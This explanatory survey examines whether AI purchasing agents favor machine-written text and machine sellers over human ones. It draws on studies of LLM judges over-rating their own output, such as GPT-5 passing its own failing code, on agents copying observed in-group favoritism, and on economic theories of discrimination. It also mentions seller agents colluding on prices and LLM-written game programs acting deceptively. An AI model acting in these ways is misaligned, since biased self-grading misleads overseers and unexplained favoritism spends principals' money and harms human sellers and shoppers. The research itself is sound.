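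Where being human does help, it helps only if the AI agent believes the person is human. A shopkeeper might use a chatbot to write an offer so that a purchasing agent won't mark it down for amateur prose. The agent may rate the polished offer higher, but it may also doubt that a person sent it.

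## Why would a language model prefer machine-written text or machine partners?

A purchasing agent that pays more for a machine-written offer could be responding to predictable prose, signs that it wrote the text itself, a label naming the text's source, or better quality. Most experiments that try to separate these causes study self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own text, because AI developers often use one model to grade the work of others. These experiments compare one machine's text with another's, so they provide only indirect evidence about how agents treat human sellers.

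### Familiar prose

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and choosing among the likely ones. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) It can also read a finished text and calculate how probable each word was. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities. For a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N).

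Suppose a teapot description includes the phrase "perfect for everyday use", and a model gives the four words probabilities of 1/4, 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Their product is 1/16, the fourth root of that is 1/2, and the perplexity is the inverse, 2. This is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely words. If the phrase is instead "perfect for slow mornings", with the same probabilities for the first two words but 1/8 for each of the last two, the perplexity is 4.

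Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) that models give higher scores to text they would have been likely to write themselves. In their experiment, GPT-4 overrated its own answers even though nobody told it which were its own. This could happen because the same network both judges the text and determines how likely it is, so text it finds likely also resembles what it would rate as a good answer. Predictable text may also simply be clearer.

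If familiarity is the cause, judges should favor predictable text whoever wrote it, and the preference should disappear among equally predictable texts. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this with four families of freely downloadable models. Judges from each family compared answers from all four families, but never answers they had written themselves. A family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in the same family than from other judges. Text from their own family was also more predictable to the judges, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for text from other families.

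When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the same-family effect shrank by 61 percent. They don't conclude that familiarity causes 61 percent of the bias, because something else could make text both easier to predict and more highly rated. To find out how much familiarity contributes, researchers would have to vary predictability while keeping quality fixed.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that familiarity isn't always enough. Their judges checked whether answers met specific requirements. On two of the three sets of tasks, a computer could verify whether they did, for instance by running code. The researchers measured how often a judge passed an answer on a requirement that the answer had failed. They divided this error rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers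 from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

Among the quarter of answers each judge found most predictable, the ratio was 0.94 for following simple instructions, 1.03 for medical advice and 1.48 for code. Familiarity could therefore explain nearly all the self-preference on the first two tasks, but apparently not on code. The comparison is rough because a judge's own answers may still be more predictable than the others in that quarter.

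### Recognizing its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggested another cause, self-recognition, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They found that models better at recognizing their own text also favored it more strongly. If recognition is the cause, a model judging text should favor its own mainly when it can identify which text that is.

The results for code seem to fit the idea that models favor answers they recognize as their own. Pombal and colleagues asked model judges whether they had written each answer. The self-preference ratio for the judges' own code was 1.88 when they recognized it and 0.72 when they didn't. The difference was much smaller for medical advice (1.01 and 0.78) and simple instructions (1.16 and 1.09).

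But a model may identify a text as its own because it thinks the text is good, not because it recognizes its own writing. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that models tend to claim text they rate highly. The models were near-perfect at identifying their own text when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. So in the code experiment, judges may have claimed the programs they thought were correct. They would then have passed more of those programs by mistake, whether or not they recognized their own code.

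Better evidence comes from changing how well a model recognizes its own text. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to identify their own writing, then asked them which of two texts was better. After the training, the models chose their own text more often, by a median of 25 percentage points. So training in recognition can produce self-preference, though it may have worked by teaching the models to pick a certain style whenever they had to choose.

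### Labels

A label can change a score even when the text is the same. To isolate this effect, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used no prose written by the models in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale.

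Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. The researchers then labeled selections as the judge's own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points compared with labeling it as another model's, while the true source made no detectable difference. Most judges raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's.

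Chae and colleagues see the blind result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model had a recognizable pattern of choices that should have been familiar to it. That seems too strong, since the explanation is mainly about wording and every model in this experiment used the same sentences.

The label effect also appeared when the judges rated research proposals, but it was smaller. Proposals labeled as the judge's own scored higher for novelty but lower for feasibility.

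These labels separate "me" from "another model", so they can't show how a judge would treat a person. When labels do separate people from machines, judges often prefer the text labeled as human, as they did in the literary experiment by Haverals and Martin. Labels also can't explain why models preferred machine-written product descriptions, since those descriptions weren't labeled.

### Better answers

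A language model judging answers may prefer its own because it is right. Awuni and colleagues show how easily this can look like bias. Qwen's answers were the strongest in their test, and judges from Alibaba's Qwen family supported them 16 points more than other families' answers. Yi's answers were the weakest, and judges from the Yi family gave them no advantage. Compared with the support that other judges gave the same answers, both families favored their own by 7.6 points.

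A judge can also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with 37,448 comparisons. They measured how often a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was the worse of two, then replaced it with another model's bad answer to the same question. If the judge voted for the replacement just as often, self-preference didn't explain its original votes.

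On average, 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference disappeared. On math problems, Llama 3.1 70B voted for its own wrong answers 28 percent of the time, but voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, and GPT-4 was about 20 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. Some bias remained, especially on general-knowledge questions and in larger models. Qwen2.5 72B still favored its own wrong math answers by 20 points.

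Newer models can show much larger effects. In the experiment by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38 percent of the tests its own code had failed, but only 1.9 percent of those that unrelated models' code had failed. GPT-5's mistakes may be subtler and so harder to catch, but on tests that both its code and that of GPT-oss-120B, another strong model, had failed, it still passed its own code about seven times as often as the other model's. A model that misunderstands a problem while writing code may misunderstand it in the same way while checking. It would then favor its own work without recognizing it or liking familiar prose.

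Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether 20 language models favor their own answers over others of equal quality. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the 20 models' answers to 100 everyday requests, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included one of its own answers. As a baseline, the researchers used how often the model chose a given answer when neither answer in the pair was its own.

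Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, consistently chose its own answer 74 percent of the time, against a baseline of 43 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19 percent of the time, against a baseline of 42 percent. The average bias across all 20 models is less than 2 points, about the same as the own-model premium Żatuchin found in the product, paper and film data.

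However, two AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini, decided which answers were equal. In a sample of cases chosen to be close, human experts agreed with the method about 80 percent of the time on which pairs were equal. If GPT-5 and Gemini undervalued something that LongCat does well, the method would count LongCat's disagreement with them as self-preference.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places, and that the size of the bias didn't correspond to the quality of the answers. These results are a reason not to dismiss self-preference as a measurement error. Self-preference is real in some models and tasks, but its size and direction vary too much for it to be a general trait of language models.

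### What later training adds

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. If this later training caused self-preference, models that had only been pretrained shouldn't show it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found self-preference in both kinds of model, and it was no stronger after the later training. This fits the familiarity theory, since pretraining teaches a model which text to expect.

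Later training can still add to the bias, as it did when St. Amand and colleagues taught models to recognize their own writing. *Preference Leakage*, a 2025 paper cited by Pombal and colleagues, found that judge models favor models trained on text the judges had generated. Developers who train a new model on an older one's output may therefore make each model's prose more appealing to the other.

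### From self-preference to human sellers

Five different models all preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human ones. Recognition of their own text can't explain this shared preference, because four of the five hadn't written those descriptions. Models might recognize machine writing in general and favor it as similar to their own, but St. Amand and colleagues say they didn't test this broader meaning of "self".

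Better writing probably explains some of the preference, but not most of it for products, where people tended to prefer the human-written text. Familiarity is the best candidate for the rest. Models trained on similar data tend to write alike, so each should be able to predict the others' prose fairly well. The evidence is indirect, since Awuni and colleagues compared only machine-written texts, and text from other model families was less predictable to their judge models than text from the judges' own family. A direct test would check whether models choose predictable human descriptions as often as machine-written ones, and whether they choose unusual machine-written descriptions as rarely as unusual human ones.

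### Copying how groups behave

Preferences between partners need a different explanation, because an agent may know nothing about a partner except a label. The experiment by Wang and colleagues used arbitrary groups of the kind social psychologists call "minimal groups". According to the minimal-group account, models have learned from human writing to favor their own group, and they do so when a prompt divides the world into "us" and "them". If so, an agent could favor other AI agents without any special attachment to machines.

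In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested this account on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups shared points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen varied one condition at a time.

Agents favored their own group much less when they could keep points for themselves. When GPT-4.1 mini couldn't keep any points and had seen no history, the label alone led it to give its own group 6.2 more points than the other. When it could keep points, the gap fell to 1.8. Across the 12 OpenAI models with a large label effect, the median gap fell from about 6 points to about 2. The agents studied by Wang and colleagues also lost nothing by giving points away, so their favoritism might shrink in a market where a worse deal costs the buyer money.

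When giving had a cost, what agents had seen others do mattered more than the label. Ten rounds of shared history added about 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and agents extended this favoritism to strangers with the same label. To find out what in the history caused this, Chen replaced it with invented records. The table shows how many more points agents then gave the member of their own group than the outsider. Negative numbers mean the outsider got more.

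| What the agent had seen | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favors itself | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Everyone splits evenly | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The agent's group favors the other group | −5.0 | −6.7 | −3.2 |
| Each group favors itself, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous | 4.3 | −7.5 | −4.0 |

Fixed loyalty to one's own group can't explain these reversals. The agents mostly copied the behavior they had observed, although Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity toward outsiders much more readily than favoritism toward insiders. A partner's record could also outweigh the group's example. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy insider, while the four smallest still favored the insider.

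A simple test can miss an agent's favoritism. GPT-6 Astra nearly always split the points evenly in the unscripted games, so it would pass such a test. It favored its own group only after seeing a record of others doing the same.

Chen's agents played for points with no real value, in groups that contained no people, and rewording the prompt removed the history effect in some of the smaller models. The agents studied by Wang and colleagues did not favor their own side against people, which they should have done if "AI" and "human" were just two more team names to them. Some other influence must offset the group effect, perhaps the trained deference to people that Soffer and colleagues suggested.

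Labeling a partner as human or AI probably has a modest effect when money is involved, while observed behavior and individual reputation could have larger effects. A purchasing agent that treats human sellers fairly on its own might start passing them over after reading a record of other agents doing so. If the agent runs on a stronger model, a shopkeeper's history of good service might prevent that.

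## When is preferring a machine counterpart efficient, and when is it discrimination?

Suppose a shopkeeper offers a café owner's purchasing agent a teapot for $15, while a seller's agent offers the same teapot for $20. The purchasing agent takes the $20 offer. The shopkeeper would have needed an extra day to confirm the order, which would have cost the café $2 in lost sales. The delay justifies $2 of the $5 premium and leaves $3 unexplained.

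That $3 alone doesn't prove discrimination. The seller's agent may have given a guarantee that the purchasing agent could check, or shopkeepers may miss more deliveries than machine sellers do. But if nothing of value to the café owner explains the $3, the purchasing agent is holding people to a higher standard than machines. Economists call this discrimination, though legal definitions differ.

### What a machine seller can offer

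A seller's agent can reply at once, send prices and delivery dates as labeled data instead of prose, and answer any number of questions with almost no extra effort. This is useful because, as Bansal and colleagues point out, a business may not list every version of a product on its website, and a human shopper might have to phone to ask about the others. In their simulated market, the best buyers' agents came close to the ideal result for customers when a search tool gave them the three best-matching businesses. Shared protocols can also make payments easier to check. Google worked with more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal, to develop one that uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for purchases by agents.

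A counterpart doesn't have these advantages just because it is a machine. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, pairs of AI agents nearly always reached a deal and captured about 95 percent of the possible surplus. But they took about three rounds, while ideal bargainers would need one or two. After subtracting the cost of delay, about 66 percent of the surplus remained. A person who settles in one message can therefore be a better counterpart than a machine that takes several rounds.

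Purchasing agents may also fail to use the information that is supposed to make machines better partners. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how AI agents choose software tools from short descriptions. The agents gave checkable claims no more weight than empty praise. When praise appeared next to a numerical limit, they shifted toward tools that couldn't do the job. If an agent would pay the same premium for a slogan, a checkable guarantee does little to justify that premium.

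Speed can be overvalued too. If waiting a day costs the café $2, its agent should wait when the next day's offer is likely to be more than $2 cheaper. The agents that Bansal and colleagues tested mostly took the first proposal without making that comparison, so their preference for speed wasn't efficient.

### Cooperation through readable code

Computer programs can read each other's code before they act, and people have no equivalent. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that this can make cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

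In the version described earlier, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. Each player now submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets $3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most $1. Neither player gains by switching alone, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium, which doesn't depend on reputation or future rounds.

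The result extends to other games. A player's threat point is the highest payoff that player can secure when everyone else tries to keep it low. Programs that punish any change in the agreed text can sustain every outcome that gives all players at least their threat points. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, because one extra space in the text would turn cooperation into defection. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies sturdier programs that run the opponent's program to see what it would do, and so give the same treatment to programs that act alike. Language models can already write programs for such games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that some of these programs were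 cooperative and others deceptive.

People have a partial substitute in legal contracts, which *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes as conditional commitments, since each party promises to perform if the other does. Courts are slower and more expensive than a text comparison, so readable code could be an advantage in quick deals between strangers. But a purchasing agent gets that advantage only if it reads the seller's code. If it sees only a label and messages, it has no more assurance than with a person, and program equilibrium can't justify any of the $3.

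### Paying for a taste

If an agent gives up $3 of value to avoid a human seller and no benefit accounts for the difference, it may have what the economist Gary Becker called a taste for discrimination. Becker's encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Economic* defines the strength of a prejudice as the amount of money someone would give up to avoid dealing with a group. By that definition, the agent has a $3 taste, whatever causes it. The definition suits software well because it doesn't depend on feelings.

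In Becker's theory, the person with the prejudice pays for it. Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* explains that an employer who refuses to hire black workers has to pay more for white ones. But an AI purchasing agent spends its principal's money, so if a café owner's agent pays more to deal with other AI agents, the owner bears the cost of a preference they may not share or know about.

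A single purchase shows only that the agent will pay at least $5 more. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the full amount by showing shopping agents two matched products, adding a selling point such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one, and raising its price until the agents chose it only half the time. Six selling points each won at least 95 percent of choices at equal prices, but their value ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent of the price. For a $15 teapot, that would be between 24 cents and $3.21.

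That experiment did not label anyone as a human or machine seller, but the same method would work for those labels. Researchers would again have to control for the order of the options. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats checking for such order effects as necessary for measuring a model's preferences.

Competition can limit the harm from a taste for discrimination. Becker argued that a small minority may lose little if enough employers are unprejudiced, because its members can work for them. Shopkeepers could likewise sell to buyers whose agents don't favor machine sellers, although such buyers might be hard to find if most agents ran on the same few models.

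Becker also noticed that discrimination costs employers nothing when a minimum wage prevents the workers they reject from offering to work for less. In the teapot market, a shopkeeper can overcome a $5 disadvantage by charging slightly less than $15. If the market's operator fixes the price at $20 for everyone, the shopkeeper can't do this, and the agent can choose the machine every time without paying extra. An auditor would find no price gap, even if shopkeepers sold nothing. As Becker's theory predicts, the agents in Chen's experiments favored their own group much less when doing so meant giving up points they could have kept for themselves.

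### Judging a seller by the group average

An agent with no preference for machines as such may still treat being human as a sign that a seller is unreliable. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, trace the idea to Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow, who explained it differently.

In Phelps's theory, the decision-maker combines an individual's record with the average for the group:

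expected reliability = w × individual record + (1 − w) × group average.

The weight w is σ² / (σ² + σₑ²), where σ² measures how much reliability varies within the group and σₑ² measures how noisy the records are. A noisy record gets less weight, so the group average counts for more.

Suppose machine sellers average 90 points out of 100 for reliability and human sellers average 80. One seller of each kind has a record of 95, and w, the weight on a seller's own record, is 0.5. The agent should expect 92.5 from the machine and 87.5 from the person, even though their records are identical. If longer records raise w to 0.9, the gap shrinks from 5 points to 1.

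Phelps also showed that people with equal records can be treated differently even when the group averages are the same. For example, both averages might be 85, but machine sellers might send structured data that are easier to interpret, so that w, the weight given to the record, is 0.8 for machines and 0.5 for people. This hurts good human sellers, because a person with a record of 95 is rated 90 while a machine with the same record is rated 93. It helps poor ones, because with a record of 75 the person is rated 80 and the machine 77.

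These effects don't cancel out if the agent buys only from the top-rated seller. Fang and Moro describe a model by Cornell and Welch in which employers receive more information about one group. As the number of applicants per job grows, the chance that this group fills every position approaches 100 percent. A shopping agent that picks one seller from hundreds is in a similar position, so having clearer data about machine sellers could be enough to give them most of the sales.

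A real difference in average reliability could explain part of the unexplained $3. If 5 more shopkeepers than machine sellers in every 100 fail to deliver, and a failed order costs the café $20, the extra risk costs the café an average of $1 per order. The other $2 would reflect a preference for machine sellers or a mistaken belief about the risk. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) reviews newer theories in which decision-makers hold false beliefs about a group. For example, a purchasing agent might overestimate the risk because it learned about small shops from old complaints. Correcting that estimate would benefit both the shopkeeper and the café owner.

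Arrow's explanation doesn't require any initial difference between the groups. Low expectations of a group can discourage its members from acquiring skills, which makes the expectations correct. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, developed this idea into a model of job assignments, and the same logic applies to shopkeepers.

Suppose a stock-tracking system makes a shopkeeper's deliveries reliable. A purchasing agent can't see whether a shop has the system, but 80 percent of shops with it get good reviews, compared with 20 percent of shops without it. The agent orders only if a shop is more likely than not to have the system, and its orders are worth $100 to a shop. The system is free for 10 percent of shopkeepers, costs up to $60 for another 60 percent, and costs more for the rest.

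If the agent believes that 70 percent of shops have the system, a good review raises its estimate of the chance that a shop has it to 90 percent, and a bad review lowers it to 37 percent. So the agent orders from shops with good reviews. Getting the system raises a shopkeeper's chance of an order from 20 to 80 percent, which is worth $60, so 70 percent of shopkeepers get it, as the agent believed.

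If the agent believes that only 10 percent of shopkeepers have the system, a good review raises its estimate to only 31 percent, so it never orders. The system then earns shopkeepers nothing, and only the 10 percent who get it free have it, which makes this belief correct too.

Human sellers could be stuck with low expectations while equally capable machine sellers benefit from high ones. Fang and Moro call this a coordination failure, since in Coate and Loury's model both employers and workers would be better off with the higher expectations. An agent can therefore be right about the average human seller and still miss good deals that a different policy would have created. Forcing it to buy from both groups at the same rate may not help. Coate and Loury showed that a similar rule for hiring can lead employers to lower their standard for the group they doubt, which gives its members less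 reason to invest in skills.

### The outcome test

Becker proposed an outcome test, which looks for a double standard in the results of decisions. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates the test with loans. If a bank lends to minority applicants only when they are exceptionally qualified, those borrowers should repay more often than its white borrowers. Similarly, if a purchasing agent demands more from shopkeepers than from machines, the shopkeepers it chooses should deliver more reliably than the machines it chooses.

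The test is attractive because the auditor doesn't need to know everything the agent knew about each seller. But the auditor sees the average accepted seller, while a double standard affects borderline ones.

Simoiu and colleagues give an example in which police search every driver who is at least 10 percent likely to be carrying something illegal. White drivers have either a 1 or a 75 percent chance, and black drivers either a 1 or a 50 percent chance, so searches succeed 75 percent of the time for white drivers and 50 percent for black drivers. Police apply the same standard to everyone, but because searches of black drivers succeed less often, the outcome test suggests that police search them on weaker evidence.

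The same problem can hide discrimination. Suppose a purchasing agent requires a 90 percent chance of on-time delivery from human shopkeepers but only 80 percent from machines. It would reject a shopkeeper with an 87 percent chance and accept a machine with an 82 percent chance. Now suppose that all the shopkeepers it accepts have a 92 percent chance, while one in five of the machines it accepts has an 82 percent chance and the rest have 97 percent. The accepted machines average 94 percent, so the outcome test wrongly suggests that the agent is tougher on machines.

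Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combine the outcome test with a comparison of acceptance rates. They prove that if an agent accepts human shopkeepers less often than machine sellers, and the shopkeepers it accepts do better, it must be holding shopkeepers to a higher standard. The proof assumes that, among sellers the agent considers equally reliable, the share who are human steadily rises or steadily falls as reliability increases.

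Gaebler and Goel found that the equivalent condition roughly held in data on lending, education and criminal justice. They expect it to hold when good and bad cases are about equally hard to tell apart in both groups. The difficulty may differ between groups in a market where machines send structured data and people write emails. Clearer data could make the agent more confident in the best machines and raise the average quality of the machines it accepts, which would make a double standard against people harder to detect.

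The outcome also has to include price and delay. Counting only on-time deliveries would miss the $3 in the teapot example, since both sellers might deliver every order on time. An auditor should compare what the purchases were worth to the café owner, and Gaebler and Goel's method can handle outcomes measured in money.

Even a perfect outcome test wouldn't detect an agent that marks a shopkeeper down because shopkeepers really are less reliable on average. Such an agent holds everyone to the same standard of expected reliability, and Simoiu and colleagues say they test only for taste-based discrimination.

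### Harder cases

Efficiency and fairness may conflict when the reliable shopkeeper pays for other shopkeepers' failures. The $1 deduction is accurate for the group, but this shopkeeper never misses a delivery. The deduction is hard to avoid for a new seller with no history. For an established seller, the efficiency argument depends on how much it costs to check the seller's record. Arrow's theory assumes that employers have to pay to find out whether a worker is skilled. Software can read a delivery history for a fraction of a cent, so an agent that relies on the group average instead puts the shopkeeper at a disadvantage to save almost nothing.

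A choice can also be efficient for the principals while harming someone outside the deal. Some of this harm is ordinary competition. If both sellers charge $15, choosing the faster machine saves the café $2, and the shopkeeper loses a sale that another shop gains. But sellers' agents that can read each other's code could also use that ability to agree on high prices. Tennenholtz's theorem applies to that agreement too, and the shoppers who pay those prices aren't players in the game. Contracts can also keep prices high. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites research showing that promises to match competitors' prices can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice.

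Sometimes the market's design creates the advantage that seems to justify preferring machines. Suppose an operator accepts offers only through a software channel that closes after one second. No shopkeeper can use it unaided, so every purchasing agent buys from a machine without comparing one with a person. If an agent is buying a teapot that a café needs by Friday, a reply within an hour would be soon enough, so the one-second limit can't count as an efficiency reason for preferring machines.

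A market can use structured data and signed payments without excluding people. Bansal and colleagues note that their protocol for searching, negotiating and paying would work the same way for a human user as for an AI agent. An operator could give shopkeepers a web form with the same fields that machines fill in, keep offers open for an hour, and measure whether buyers lose anything by waiting.

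## How do people fare in markets shared with AI-assisted and automated traders?

A waiting period helps shopkeepers only if they lose money because they are slow. Experiments with real trades can show whether people earn less than machines and, sometimes, why. Most of them measure only the gap in capability between people and machines. The machines either had no way to tell who was human, dealt only with people, or dealt only with other machines. None of these experiments was designed to measure both whether AI agents favor other AI agents and how much people earn, and none does.

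### People and robots in one auction

The oldest experiments use a continuous double auction, the format of the main electronic stock exchanges. Buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices whenever they like, and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an asking price. The experimenter privately tells each buyer what a unit is worth and each seller what it costs.

*Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) describes six auctions run at IBM with similar numbers of people and software traders. The software traders earned more than the people in all six. This was unexpected, because all-human and all-software markets had both come close to perfect efficiency in earlier experiments. Prices in the mixed auctions also stayed far from equilibrium, the level at which supply matches demand.

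The winning programs were simple. One of them, ZIP, sets its price by adding a profit margin to its cost, so a ZIP seller with a cost of $2.00 and a margin of 10 percent asks for $2.20. It raises the margin when trades happen at higher prices and lowers it when other sellers undercut it. According to *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, a review hosted by the UK government, Dave Cliff invented ZIP to find out how little intelligence a lifelike market needs, not to beat people.

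De Luca and Cliff (2011), in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux*, repeated the experiment with six people and six robots per session. None of the people had traded professionally, and the best two in each session won a bonus. Each person had a matching robot with the same costs or values, so neither group started with an advantage. Two sessions used ZIP, and the other two used GDX, a program that estimates how likely each price is to be accepted and weighs trading now against trading later.

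| Robots in the session | Robots' surplus compared with people's | Trades between a person and a robot |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP | 5% more | 35% |
| ZIP | 11% more | 30% |
| GDX | 36% more | 40% |
| GDX | 35% more | 44% |

The robots earned more than they would have if every unit had sold at the equilibrium price, so some of their gain came at people's expense. People earned about 95 percent of what they would have earned at that price when they traded against ZIP robots, and about 80 percent against GDX robots.

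The robots' better bargaining explains these losses more easily than exclusion does. People lost most in the GDX sessions, which had the most trades between people and robots. If the robots had hurt people by avoiding them, people should have lost most where they traded least with robots. Four sessions are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't look like robots favoring each other. De Luca and Cliff, in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, reported that another type of robot, called Adaptive-Aggressive, also dominated.

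People may do better when they know that a market includes software agents. *Interaction of Human and Artificial Agents on Double Auction Markets* reports that human traders behaved more efficiently when the experimenters told them such agents were present.

### When speed backfires

The largest of these auction experiments, *Speed traps* (Peng, Shachat and colleagues, 2025), had much less gloomy results. In it, 746 students in Wuhan traded for money in markets made up of people, ZIP robots or both. Slow robots acted about once every five seconds and fast ones about once a second.

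Some markets had three people and three robots on each side. With fast robots, people earned 49.0 percent of the possible surplus and the robots earned 49.9 percent. Fast robot buyers did better than human buyers, but fast robot sellers did worse than human sellers, so IBM's result held only for buyers. With slow robots, people earned 51.1 percent and the robots earned 47.3 percent.

These markets also show how speed can produce a pattern that looks like favoring. If traders met at random, half of all trades would be between a person and a robot. With fast robots, only 36 percent were, and robots traded with each other more often than chance would predict. With slow robots, the share of mixed trades rose to 48 percent. The fast robots weren't favoring each other, because ZIP responds only to prices and to what happens to offers, whoever made them. They traded with each other at the start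 of each period, before people could act.

In other markets, people filled one side and robots the other. This table shows the percentage of the possible surplus that went to the people.

| People's position | Facing people | Facing slow robots | Facing fast robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sellers, six buyers opposite | 48.7 | 45.1 | 78.9 |
| Six buyers, six sellers opposite | 50.2 | 55.2 | 83.8 |
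| Two sellers, six buyers opposite | 61.2 | 57.1 | 92.3 |
| Six buyers, two sellers opposite | 37.1 | 37.0 | 73.5 |
| One seller, six buyers opposite | 76.2 | 81.3 | 97.0 |
| Six buyers, one seller opposite | 18.3 | 10.8 | 65.4 |

People did about as well against slow robots as against other people, with no statistically significant differences. They did far better against fast robots. Even a fast robot with a monopoly got only 33 percent of the surplus, compared with the 89 percent it should have earned in theory.

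Peng and colleagues call this a speed trap. If a fast robot doesn't sell, it soon lowers its price, then lowers it again a moment later, so a person only has to wait for a better price. When all six robot buyers were fast, they bid the price up until human sellers got nearly the most the robots would pay. The robots improved over the eight trading periods, but people kept most of their advantage.

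Speed may not be the whole cause, because the fast robots also reacted to rejected offers, while the slow ones ignored them. A fast robot that held its price after a rejection might have avoided the trap. A fast robot isn't necessarily a strong opponent for a shopkeeper, at least when the shopkeeper has time to wait and the robot has nobody else to trade with.

### What if AI can learn only from prices?

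ZIP dates from the 1990s, and modern trading software can learn from experience. In *The Limits of AI Trading*, Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to work out when such software would earn more than people. In the model, traders repeatedly buy and sell an asset of uncertain value. Each person has a private, imperfect estimate of that value. The AI traders have no estimate of their own and learn by trial and error how much to buy at each price.

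The AI traders can still profit, because people's private information affects the price. But the most sophisticated people always earn more than the AI traders, because they know everything the price reveals and also have their own estimates.

Less sophisticated people use their own estimates correctly but learn nothing from prices. They still earn more than the AI whenever

σz > ψσv / (2γ).

Here σz measures random trading by people who know nothing about the asset, ψ measures how many informed human traders are in the market, σv measures how much the asset's value varies, and γ is a trading cost. In an example from Dou and colleagues, ψ is 0.6 and σv and γ are both 1, so the threshold is 0.3. Above it, random trading makes prices too unreliable for the AI to learn much from them.

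The AI is guaranteed a chance to beat the less sophisticated people only if σz is below a lower threshold, which is 0.15 in the example. Even then, it beats them only when their private estimates are moderately accurate. If the estimates are very accurate, these people do well without learning from prices, and if they are very inaccurate, prices contain too little information for the AI to use.

The AI traders also reduce each other's profits. They all learn the same strategy, so each one earns less as their number grows, and with enough of them, profit per trader approaches zero.

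These results depend on the assumption that only people have private information. Suppose a shopkeeper knows that a festival will fill the town's cafés on Friday. The shopkeeper has an advantage over a purchasing agent that sees only teapot prices, but not over one that can read the festival's website. The model therefore supports only the conclusion that people can stay ahead of AI traders while they know something useful that the AI can't find out directly, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

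### Business students against GPT-5

Bargaining in words gives a language model more ways to use its abilities than an auction does. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students finishing a negotiation course at an American business school bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5. Each side knew only its own interests, and they had up to six rounds of messages to reach a deal.

In a scenario called Main Street, students sold a property to GPT-5 and negotiated only the price. Students got 39.7 percent of the surplus on average, and GPT-5 got the rest. If the shopkeeper and the café owner divided their $12 surplus the same way, the teapot would sell for $16.76 instead of the $18 that would split it evenly.

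In Hire Talent, a recruiter and a job candidate negotiated several terms of an offer. Students got 53.8 percent and GPT-5 got 46.2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

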